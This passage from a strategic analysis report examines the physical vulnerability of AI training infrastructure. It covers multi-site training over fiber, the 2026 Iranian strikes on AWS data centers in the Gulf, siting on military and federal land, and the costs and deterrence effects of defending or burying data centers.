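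Some designs work without a coordinator. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging models between randomly chosen pairs of sites, using models with up to about a billion parameters. Each round of pairing removes about half of the remaining disagreement between sites, measured as the squared distance from the average. If a link fails, the models drift slightly further apart, whereas the usual exchange around a ring may have to start again.

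The fiber is difficult to protect because no government could guard every kilometer of a 4,800-kilometer cable along public highways. One cut in Epoch AI's ring would leave all the sites connected the long way around, but two cuts in different places would split the sites into two groups. Repairing a cable usually takes much less time than replacing a data center, so an attacker who wanted a long delay would have to keep cutting the cable. Extra routes would help if they were truly separate.

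How much an outage matters depends on the training method. A run that synchronizes every few seconds has to stop or regroup almost at once, while sites using DiLoCo can carry on alone for a while. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated what such training needs from long-distance fiber. On a small test task, each site could miss 2% of exchanges with little effect. Missing between a fifth and a quarter of them raised the final error by about 7% if the outages were short and 16% if they were long. Deliberate cuts would tend to cause long outages.

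Reddy also found that the sites could send about 5 bits for each number in an update, compared with the 16 commonly used. At 1,000 kilometers, this would let the same fiber carry three times as many updates. Training could tolerate some errors in most of those bits, but errors in the small share that set the scale for whole blocks of numbers could ruin the run. Equipment that checks the data and discards damaged blocks should deal with accidental errors.

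These figures come from a network with only 22,000 parameters. In a test on a language model with 70 million parameters, missing a fifth of the exchanges raised the error by only about 2%, whether the outages were short or long. But that test covered only the beginning of training. Neither result is a safe guide to how long a frontier project could keep training without its cables.

Links between sites also make secrecy harder. Each synchronization sends an update about as large as the model itself, unless the sites compress it. A link fast enough for training could therefore carry out the whole model in the time one synchronization takes, which is two minutes in the slower version of Epoch AI's network. A project could hardly train one model across several buildings and also apply a strict version of the outgoing data limit in Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard. It would have to control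 what traveled over the link and rely on the link's encryption.

### How Google and Microsoft connect their sites

Google has trained across sites for years. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model in 2023, at multiple sites and on multiple clusters within them, according to DCD's *Training Google's Gemini*. Epoch AI describes the training of the later Gemini 2.5 as a data-parallel run across several nearby buildings. In 2026 Google Cloud announced Virgo, a network that can extend across multiple data centers.

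Many of Google's sites are close together. Patel and colleagues described three sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Google had a similar group of three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. An enemy would have to hit each campus in a group separately, but a regional blackout could shut down the whole group.

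Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes an OpenAI paper on power use that refers to training across "multiple datacenters in the same grid." Training at several sites gives little protection from a power failure if the sites share a grid.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that combines new fiber with cables the company had bought years earlier. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the US in a year.

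The connection lets the company train one model across both sites, but the company can also use them for separate jobs. If a run became too large for either site alone and one site were lost, the project could not finish the model on schedule at the other, so having two sites would not provide a backup.

### Work that spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication between sites. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the training chips adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the chip time, and each site can do it alone, even with a model that is a few updates old. The sites send back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient.

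The developer Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines generated answers, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a run with the training chips in one data center and the answer-generating chips in another. One group of answer-generating chips fetched each new version of the model over the link between the two sites, and the others copied it locally, which cut a full training step from 68 seconds to 60.

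If a project divided the work as INTELLECT-2 did, four fifths of its chips could be at scattered sites, and losing a few would only slow the run. The remaining fifth would update the model, and they would still be a tempting target because the model would stop improving without them. The project would need a second group of chips that could take over the updates. It would also have to send every new version of the weights to all the scattered sites, so a thief could target the least secure one.

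Running a finished model is even easier to spread over many sites, since each site can answer requests on its own. If AI systems took over AI research, much of the project's compute would go to running them, as in Hendrycks's example of 100,000 AI researchers. Those systems could work at many sites, though their larger experiments might need big groups of chips. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt network to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, so its design for a single conventional training run is a worst case.

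### Training over the internet

Some developers have trained models on scattered machines connected by the ordinary internet. According to Epoch AI, training a model as large as DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion parameters) with conventional data parallelism would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Methods like DiLoCo, compression and splitting the model among machines make internet training manageable for smaller models.

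At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued. Epoch AI thinks there are enough ways to reduce communication between sites, but that volunteers and small companies won't gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the world's largest volunteer computing project, could have trained a model like GPT-4 in 100 days, but nothing near the present frontier.

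A government with its own data centers and fiber doesn't need volunteers' computers, so training projects that rely on them matter to it mainly as tests of methods that could keep a damaged network running on poor connections. A rival could also use these methods to combine sites small enough to escape notice, though it would still have to obtain the chips.

### Why companies still prefer big campuses

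The main commercial reason to spread training over many sites is access to electricity. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Utilities also hesitate to build expensive power lines for one customer that might go bankrupt. Smaller sites can use the grid's spare capacity. One study that Epoch AI cites found 76 gigawatts of it, available if data centers cut their demand for 22 hours a year.

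Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single large campus whenever they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, and engineers have to coordinate schedules, saved copies and repairs across many places. Each site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and a cable that crosses state lines needs more permits. A campus can also run any training method designed for distant sites, while a new method that required heavy communication might work only on a campus.

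Crusoe, a data center developer, has designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks companies will mostly use networks of sites for training runs above 10 gigawatts, with each site ranging from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. Losing one of the largest sites would still be a severe setback.

These commercial reasons are unrelated to surviving an attack. A company that loses a campus bears only part of the harm to the country, so it has little reason to pay for spare coordinators, extra cable routes or sites on separate grids. A government could pay for them, and the fiber would be a small part of the bill. It would cost far more to guard all 23 sites as heavily as a single site, and to keep enough spare chips to finish the run on time after losing several sites.

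## What the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centers did

Cloud companies have long spread their customers' work over several sites so that a fire or power cut at one site does not stop the work. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit a network built this way by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Reuters called the damage in the United Arab Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

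### The strikes of March 1

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Its drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone damaged an AWS data center in Bahrain when it came down nearby.

In its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, Amazon said only that "objects" had struck a data center and started a fire at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time. Nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, the company confirmed that the objects were drones, according to The Stack.

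The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply. Firefighters then shut off the outside power and the backup generators while they put out the fires, and the fire suppression systems soaked some equipment that the drones had missed.

About 60 AWS services in the region had problems, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. They included the basic services for renting computers, storing files and running databases. Banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed its mobile app outage on a regional IT disruption, without naming Amazon.

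### Why the other zones could not take over

AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network equipment. Fast links connect the zones, and if one fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE region, and the third had connection problems even though it was not hit. In Bahrain, one zone lost power for a long time.

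TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that zones are meant to back each other up after a local failure such as a fire. This works well when failures are independent. If each of three zones is down 1% of the time, two or more will be down together only 0.03% of the time. But an attacker can target all three on the same day. If each attack has a 60% chance of success and the region needs two working zones, the attacker has a 65% chance of knocking out the region. That is slightly higher than the chance of knocking out a single building, though it would take more drones. If each attack has a 30% chance of success, the risk to the region falls to 22%, so this redundancy helps only when each attack is more likely to fail than succeed.

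Spare capacity also limits how many lost zones the others can cover for. Three equal zones can cover for the loss of one if they normally run at no more than two thirds of capacity. To cover for the loss of two, they would have to run at no more than one third, so the owner would need three times as much hardware as it used. Few companies would pay for that much extra hardware to prepare for a war.

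Most customers recovered because they had a copy of their data somewhere else. AWS told them on March 2 to move important data out of the UAE region. By September, most had restarted operations in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach, according to a company statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS leaves it to customers to arrange distant backups, so those who had relied only on neighboring zones were much worse off. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds that the attacks weaken the case for keeping a country's data on its own soil, since the safest copies were abroad.

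### Later strikes and an unfinished recovery

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March. On April 1, Iranian missiles hit the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that hosts AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). Bahrain confirmed that attack. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reports that Dubai's government denied the claim.

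An internal AWS memo from that time listed some zones in both countries as "hard down," meaning completely unavailable, and gave no date for their return (Morales, *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*). Bahrain also has three zones, and when a second one failed in April, the whole region went offline. At the end of the month, AWS told customers that repairs would take several months.

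The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. On July 21 the IRGC announced that its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. When *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported the claim, Bahraini, American and Amazon officials had not responded. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, any damage had no visible effect on Amazon's services because the region was already offline and its customers had moved.

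On September 15, AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in the one of the three UAE zones that "objects" had struck on March 1. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work continued on the other two UAE zones and on equipment that the whole region shares. AWS was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE but gave no completion date, and it promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

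Recovery was therefore still incomplete six and a half months after the first strikes. This delay is a poor measure of how long it takes to repair a data center, because Iran attacked Bahrain again while the first damage was still unrepaired, and Amazon had little reason to rush new machines into a war zone that most of its customers had left.

The financial loss was small for a company of Amazon's size. Amazon waived all usage charges in the two regions for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, so the waiver was about 1% of an average month's revenue. The estimate doesn't include damage to buildings and equipment or later months without billing.

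### What Iran said, and what remains disputed

The IRGC claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Iran's Fars News Agency gave a different reason for the Bahrain strike, saying Iran had targeted the site to find out what role such centers played in enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

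These accounts are not entirely consistent. Amazon said that the drone in Bahrain landed near its site, which could mean that Iran missed or that it was aiming at something else. On April 2, the IRGC described its latest attack in Bahrain as its "first action" against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). That phrase is odd if the IRGC had already been targeting Amazon for a month, although it may have meant only the first attack of a new campaign, since it called the strike retaliation for assassinations.

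RUSI considers it "highly likely" that Iran hit the two UAE sites on purpose. Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely, and a drone that can be steered to a chosen building is unlikely to hit a data center by accident. A junior commander, rather than the leadership, could have given the order. RUSI suggests that Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life there, and would have welcomed any harm to American or Israeli operations.

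RUSI also thinks Iran almost certainly didn't know whether either military was using those particular buildings. Cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building, and they can move work between buildings at will. The US military runs some work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. Amazon would not comment on Iran's claim, and outsiders don't know whether the strikes interrupted any of that work.

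The attacks bear on the argument that rivals could not tell a dangerous AI project from a harmless data center. Iran apparently attacked without being able to tell military data centers from civilian ones. Poor intelligence may restrain a government that wants to stop one particular project, but it does much less to restrain one that wants to hurt an enemy's economy or send a message.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

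In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was also a possible target. Stargate UAE is the $30 billion, one-gigawatt first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The video showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people later confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted. If Iran could find an unfinished gigawatt-scale site, the United States and China should have little trouble doing so.

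Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Six people described the likely changes to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The project would probably change from one 10-square-mile campus to a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground, with interceptors and jamming equipment to stop drones and missiles. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection.

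The plan was not final, and Reuters could not establish what it would cost or how long it would delay construction. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. The changes would help less in the UAE than in a large country. Iran has already hit targets around the Gulf, so moving a data center to another emirate would not take it out of range, and each new site would need its own air defenses.

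Investors did not abandon the region. Speakers at a June forum said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). In November OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services, while Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

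OpenAI expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, well over a year after the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites The Wall Street Journal for that detail. The war is an obvious explanation for the delay, though commercial reasons could also have delayed a deal that large. Gulf money can still pay for AI data centers in safer places, and the UAE had already agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites.

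### How much applies to a training campus

The AWS sites were ordinary cloud data centers, but a frontier training campus has the same weaknesses on a larger scale. Its cooling units and generators stand in the open, and its fences and cameras are meant to stop people on the ground. Iran disabled data centers with drones that cost far less than the buildings, which makes Harris and Harris's warning about cheap strikes more believable. Their estimate that repairs would take six months to a year also looks reasonable, although the war slowed Amazon's repairs.

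Amazon's customers could move to other regions because Amazon had spare computers there. A centralized project would find this much harder. If it kept most of its country's AI chips on one campus, it would have nowhere of similar size to go, because no cloud company keeps hundreds of thousands of advanced chips idle in case a customer needs them.

The project could at least avoid losing its data by keeping a copy of the weights and the latest state of its training run at a distant site. Such a copy takes up little space compared with a bank's records, and it would have survived everything that happened in the Gulf. AWS's permanent losses are a good reason to keep one, even though a project that fears theft might prefer to hold everything on one campus. A training run can restart from a saved copy, so it also tolerates interruption better than a bank, whose customers notice within minutes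 that their app is down.

Google's groups of campuses 15 to 50 miles apart resemble AWS's zones more than its regions. That spacing protects a training run from a fire at one campus, but a country that could hit one campus could probably hit the others on the same day. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are far enough apart that an attacker would have to treat them as separate targets.

Distance also protects American campuses, unlike Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, which are close to Iran. An attacker would need long-range missiles to reach Memphis, or people inside the United States to launch drones from nearby.

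The attacks are weak evidence about whether China would strike an American project in peacetime. Iran had no nuclear weapons, its enemies were already bombing it, and they had just killed its leader. Hitting a data center added little to the retaliation it faced. If China did the same in peacetime, it would be starting a war with a nuclear power. By its own account, Iran also was not trying to slow anyone's AI research. It described the July strike as revenge for an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, so a country's data centers can become targets in a dispute that has nothing to do with AI.

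## Siting on federal and military land, and hardening

Amazon's Gulf data centers had little more protection than other commercial buildings. Since 2025 the US government has offered AI developers land on military bases and at nuclear sites, some of which armed guards already patrol. Building there could be a step toward the fortified project that Aschenbrenner wanted, but so far officials have promoted it mainly as a quick way to get land, permits and electricity.

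### From two executive orders to a list of sites

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 in January 2025, during his last week in office. It required the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites where private companies could build data centers for frontier AI. Developers had to supply enough clean power for their sites and follow security standards that covered buildings, supply chains and model weights. President Trump revoked the order that July. In Executive Order 14318, he told agencies to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, and told the defense secretary to lease suitable base land to developers. His order dropped the clean power requirement and the security standards for model weights.

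The Energy Department had already listed 16 possible federal sites in April 2025. In July the Department of Energy chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force began offering base land that October, and the Army followed. The latest announcements give this picture:

| Place | Developer | Size | Status |
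|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 GW | Partnership announced July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | Chosen for lease negotiations in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | None | 245 acres | Energy Department turned down all proposals for now |
| Idaho | Selection planned for December 2025 | About 44,000 acres | Applications closed November 2025 |
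| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Exclusive negotiations from March 2026; opening planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Exclusive negotiations from March 2026; opening planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Five Air Force bases | None for Arnold, Tennessee | Over 3,000 acres | Offered October 2025 |
| Three Alaska bases (Air Force) | Open to bids | 4,700 acres | Proposals due May 2026 |
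| Nine more Army bases | Open to bids | Varies | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

Paducah has the largest plan, with more than $100 billion of private money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Kentucky regulators still had to approve the power contract. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons complex, stressed that choosing Amentum for negotiations at Savannah River was not a final award. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026) that Oak Ridge lost out because the Energy Department preferred to finish leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, a site outside the original four. For Idaho, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) listed December 19, 2025 as the expected selection date.

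The Army's first two projects are much smaller than a national AI project would be. Each will cost about $2 billion, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, which cites the Financial Times. If that covers only buildings, each project would have a capacity of roughly 220 megawatts, at the cost per megawatt Epoch AI assumed for its 10-gigawatt network. If it also covers chips, the capacity would be only about 50 megawatts, at New Carlisle's cost per megawatt.

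Demand for base land has been uneven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* describes a dozen parcels on offer in Alaska. But Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reports that no company submitted a proposal for Arnold Air Force Base. The world's five largest AI sites are all commercial developments, so developers don't need federal land to build large sites.

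### Why the government offers the land

The Energy Department gives lower energy costs and the global AI race as its reasons. The Army wants electricity. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that it will consider a power plant without a data center, but not the reverse. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that a developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

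The Air Force wants rent, backup power and base improvements from companies that build AI data centers on its land. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* explains that private companies will own the buildings and use them mainly for commercial work. It advertises the security of "military-patrolled federal property," but also says the Air Force will try to move the base fence so that data center workers can stay outside it and don't have to go through base security. Moving the fence would be convenient for a commercial tenant but would remove much of the protection. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) noted that the plan raised security concerns of its own by bringing private business onto military land.

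When a developer builds its own power source, the Air Force also requires first claim on the electricity during a grid outage. If a base needed 50 megawatts and the developer's plant produced 500, the data center would lose a tenth of its supply. That is a small loss for a large campus, but it would come during an outage, which an attacker might cause.

### What a base adds

A guarded perimeter makes a data center harder to enter, photograph from the ground or approach in a truck. Military police can arrest trespassers, and soldiers can arrive faster than they would at a private campus. Many bases also control the airspace above them. Federal law lets the armed forces disable drones over certain installations, while private companies generally can't disable drones themselves.

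These advantages have limits. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights, and the military did not shoot them down. Most American bases also have no missile defenses of their own. The parcels at Edwards are attractive partly because they are close to transmission lines and fiber routes, but these continue for many miles beyond the base, where its guards cannot protect them.

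Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, which remote bases allow. The Air Force notes that none of its parcels at Edwards is near a populated area. But Savannah River processes tritium for American nuclear weapons. An attack on a data center there could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and that misunderstanding would be far more dangerous for both sides.

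### Whether a base makes a data center a lawful target

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a lawful target in war if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if attacking it offers a definite military advantage. China has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but its military uses a similar definition.

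Army ownership of the land under a commercial data center does not by itself make the center a lawful target; whom the center serves matters more. Wallstreetcn reports that the Army will take computing capacity in return for its land and eventually wants campuses that combine commercial computing with sensitive military data. An enemy could reasonably call such a campus a military objective. It could make the same argument about a power plant committed to keeping a base running for two weeks, even if the data center next door served only commercial customers.

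A data center beside a lawful target is also at greater risk, even if nobody is aiming at it. Missiles aimed at a runway or an ammunition store can miss, and the law allows some harm to nearby civilian property if it is not excessive compared with the military gain.

These rules cover how countries may fight a war, not whether they may start one. A Chinese strike on an American data center in peacetime would be an illegal use of force wherever the building stood, unless China could justify it as self-defense. Putting the data center on a military base would weaken its legal protection mainly in a war that had already begun for other reasons.

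### Intruders and drones

Hardening is cheapest against attackers on the ground. Guards, locked equipment yards and vetted staff stop most of them. A wire fence alone is not enough, because an attacker may be able to do damage from outside it. In 2013 gunmen outside the fence of a California substation damaged 17 transformers with rifles, and repairs took nearly a month. A solid wall would have hidden the equipment and stopped many of the bullets.

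Small drones can fly over a perimeter wall, and an attacker can bring them close before launching them. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them in Siberia, and hit bombers thousands of kilometers from the front despite the bases' military perimeters.

Jamming, guns and small interceptors can stop many drones but seldom all of them. If a site's defenses stop each drone 90% of the time, an attacker who sends 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The site therefore also has to survive a few hits. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around some of its most important transformers, which protect them well against drones and flying debris but less well against heavy missiles. A data center could build similar shelters and space out its cooling units so that a fire in one wouldn't spread to the rest. Shelters can't easily cover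 everything, though, because cooling equipment needs airflow.

### Missiles

A cruise missile typically carries several hundred kilograms of explosive and can go through an ordinary roof. It also flies low, so ground radar may detect it late. With enough warning, short-range interceptors can protect one campus. The United States keeps such a system around Washington, D.C., but few other places in the country have one. Extending it to a single national project would be practical, but covering every large data center, including the 99 that Epoch AI lists, would be much harder.

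Ballistic missiles arrive much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues write that above-ground data centers "cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles," which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. This is slightly overstated, because American-made Patriot batteries in Ukraine have shot down Russian Kinzhal missiles, which reach hypersonic speeds but mostly follow a ballistic path. Gliding missiles that maneuver in flight are harder to intercept.

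A Patriot battery can protect only a small area against such missiles, and an attacker can launch more than the battery can stop. Suppose the defenders fire two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor works 70% of the time. They would stop 91% of the missiles, but if ten arrive, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets through. The paper's conclusion is therefore reasonable for a determined attack by a major power, even though defenders can stop individual missiles.

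The existing American defense against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The Pentagon built it to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea, not one by China or Russia. President Trump's Golden Dome program is meant to go much further, with interceptors in space as well as on the ground. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. That month the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the space-based interceptors alone at $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. A data center planner could not count on such a system, and an attacker might send more missiles than it could intercept.

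Golden Dome would also alarm rivals for reasons unrelated to data centers. A shield that protected Paducah from Chinese missiles would also protect American cities, which would weaken China's ability to retaliate in a nuclear war. This would give the United States a decisive advantage much like the one China would fear from superintelligence. A few short-range batteries around a campus would not weaken China's ability to retaliate.

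### How much burial would cost

The remaining way to protect chips from missiles is to put them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into "the several hundreds of billions," though they show no calculation for either estimate. They add that cooling would be difficult, that expanding the site tenfold later would be almost impossible, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction.

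The time estimate is plausible. The largest sites now take just under two years to build, so building one underground would take six to ten years. The US military needed about five years in the 1960s to dig and equip a command center of about five acres inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The buildings planned for Stargate Abilene have about 4 million square feet of floor space, or 92 acres. Many crews could dig at once, but they would still have to install power, cooling and ventilation through a limited number of tunnels.

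Delay is a serious drawback because AI computing sites are growing so quickly. Even the lower estimate implies four extra years, during which the record for compute at one site would grow about 120-fold if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year. The owner could avoid installing old chips by ordering them last, but the builders would have to guess years ahead how much power and cooling those chips would need.

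The cost is harder to believe if it covers only what burial adds. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network would cost about $240 billion even above ground, nearly all of it for chips and buildings, so a total in the hundreds of billions could describe a very large project in which digging was a small part of the cost.

A rough calculation suggests that putting a gigawatt-scale site underground would cost well short of hundreds of billions of dollars. Halls 10 meters high with the floor area of Abilene would require removing about 10 million tonnes of rock. Workers on Switzerland's Gotthard Base Tunnel removed about 28 million tonnes, and the whole railway tunnel cost around $12 billion. At the same cost per tonne, the halls would cost a little over $4 billion, about a tenth of the capital cost of New Carlisle. Wide halls need more support than narrow tunnels, and underground cooling would add a good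 deal more, so the real figure could be several times higher. The Gotthard tunnel also took 17 years, which supports the view that time is a bigger obstacle than cost.

Existing underground data centers avoid most of the digging. Norway's Lefdal data center occupies a former mine and cools its computers with water from a fjord. Its owners have planned for about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the power a one-gigawatt site would need. Others use old bunkers or limestone mines, and the Chinese company Tencent has put servers in hillside tunnels in Guizhou. These sites are good evidence that computers work well underground, but repeating the approach at a gigawatt would require a very large mine close to both power and water.

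### What happened at Fordow

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is the best recent test of whether burial can protect a site from a modern air force. Its halls are roughly 80 to 90 meters inside a mountain. On June 22, 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 12 bombs of about 30,000 pounds each on it, aimed at two ventilation shafts. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought the centrifuges had stopped working because they are extremely sensitive to vibration. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Analysts couldn't see inside the mountain, so the damage remained uncertain.

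Burial made Fordow much harder to attack, but didn't save it. American specialists had studied the site for about 15 years, and Israel had spent nine days destroying Iranian air defenses before the bombers arrived. Only the United States is known to have both a bomb that heavy and a stealth bomber that can carry it. If the US and China both buried their AI projects, the American one would be safer from the other country's conventional weapons. The US might still be able to threaten China's project while its own was out of reach, which is a poor basis for mutual deterrence.

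An underground data center would depend far more than Fordow did on outside power and cooling water, and its pipes, shafts and power lines would have to come to the surface. An attacker could stop the work by hitting those connections without reaching the chips.

The chips would probably survive such an attack better than the centrifuges did. Centrifuges spin faster than the speed of sound, while chips have no moving parts. Builders can also protect equipment from shock, as they did inside Cheyenne Mountain, where the buildings stand on large steel springs. If burial saved the chips, the owner could start again once crews had restored power and cooling.

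A cheaper approach is to bury only a small part of the project. A 50-megawatt hall would fit easily in existing mines and could hold about 60,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power. That is only 4% of Colossus 2's capacity, but the hall could protect a copy of the weights and keep the most important experiments running after an attack.

### Spare parts and on-site power

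Spare transformers would give more protection for their price than almost any other form of hardening. Suppose an attack destroys three of a campus's ten transformers and shuts down 30% of its chips. If replacements take 30 months, the campus loses nine months' worth of computing. If crews can install spares in two months, it loses about 18 days' worth. Even at $10 million each, ten spares would cost $100 million, or about a quarter of 1% of New Carlisle's capital cost. The owner would have to store the spares away from the originals and keep spare pumps, switches and cooling units, since the campus would stay offline if any one of those was missing.

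Keeping spare chips is far more expensive. A 10% reserve at a site like New Carlisle could cost billions, and the chips would lose value in storage. Using them at a second site makes more sense, even though some of that site's ordinary work would stop in an emergency.

On-site power removes the dependence on long transmission lines. Savannah River's planned 2 gigawatts of generation is twice what its data center would need, so it could in principle lose half its generators and keep running. Paducah would have 2 gigawatts of gas generation for a 1.8-gigawatt campus, so it could lose only a tenth of its generation before drawing on batteries or the grid. The developers chose these margins to sell surplus power, not to survive an attack. Both sites would at first rely on natural gas, most likely from pipelines that run outside the fence. NNSA expects nuclear power to follow at Savannah River.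 Reactors can run for many months without new fuel, but an attack near one would risk a radiation release.

### How a rival might interpret hardening

Hardening could deter an attack by making success less likely. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, warns that hardening could also provoke an attack by looking like a bid for dominance. How strong each effect would be depends on what the country builds.

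A protective measure is informative only if a country seeking dominance is much more likely to take it than a country that isn't. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that an American project is a bid for dominance, and that such a project would go underground 60% of the time but an ordinary one only 10%. If China discovers a huge excavation, its estimate should rise from 20% to 60%. If instead it sees guards and spare transformers, which we can suppose 95% of bids for dominance and 80% of ordinary projects have, its estimate should rise only to 23%. Mueller's view that most protective measures don't threaten anyone is therefore right about guards and spares, while the argument in the MAIM paper is stronger about burial.

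Burying the site would also take years, during which the project would alarm rivals while still being exposed to attack. A rival that expected to lose the ability to stop the project would have a reason to act before the burial was complete. Spare parts don't create the same deadline, because a government can buy them quickly and a rival could still damage the site afterward.

The effect on escalation is harder to judge because it depends on how Chinese leaders would view an American project, which can't be inferred from the design of its defenses. Good defenses against hackers, insiders and drones take away a rival's cheap and deniable options and leave it with missiles. That would suit Harris and Harris, who rely on the threat of retaliation. But *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, calls for states to have milder options. Strong defenses would probably deter Chinese leaders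 from attacking a project they regarded as merely unwelcome, but could push them straight to missiles if they thought it threatened their country's survival.

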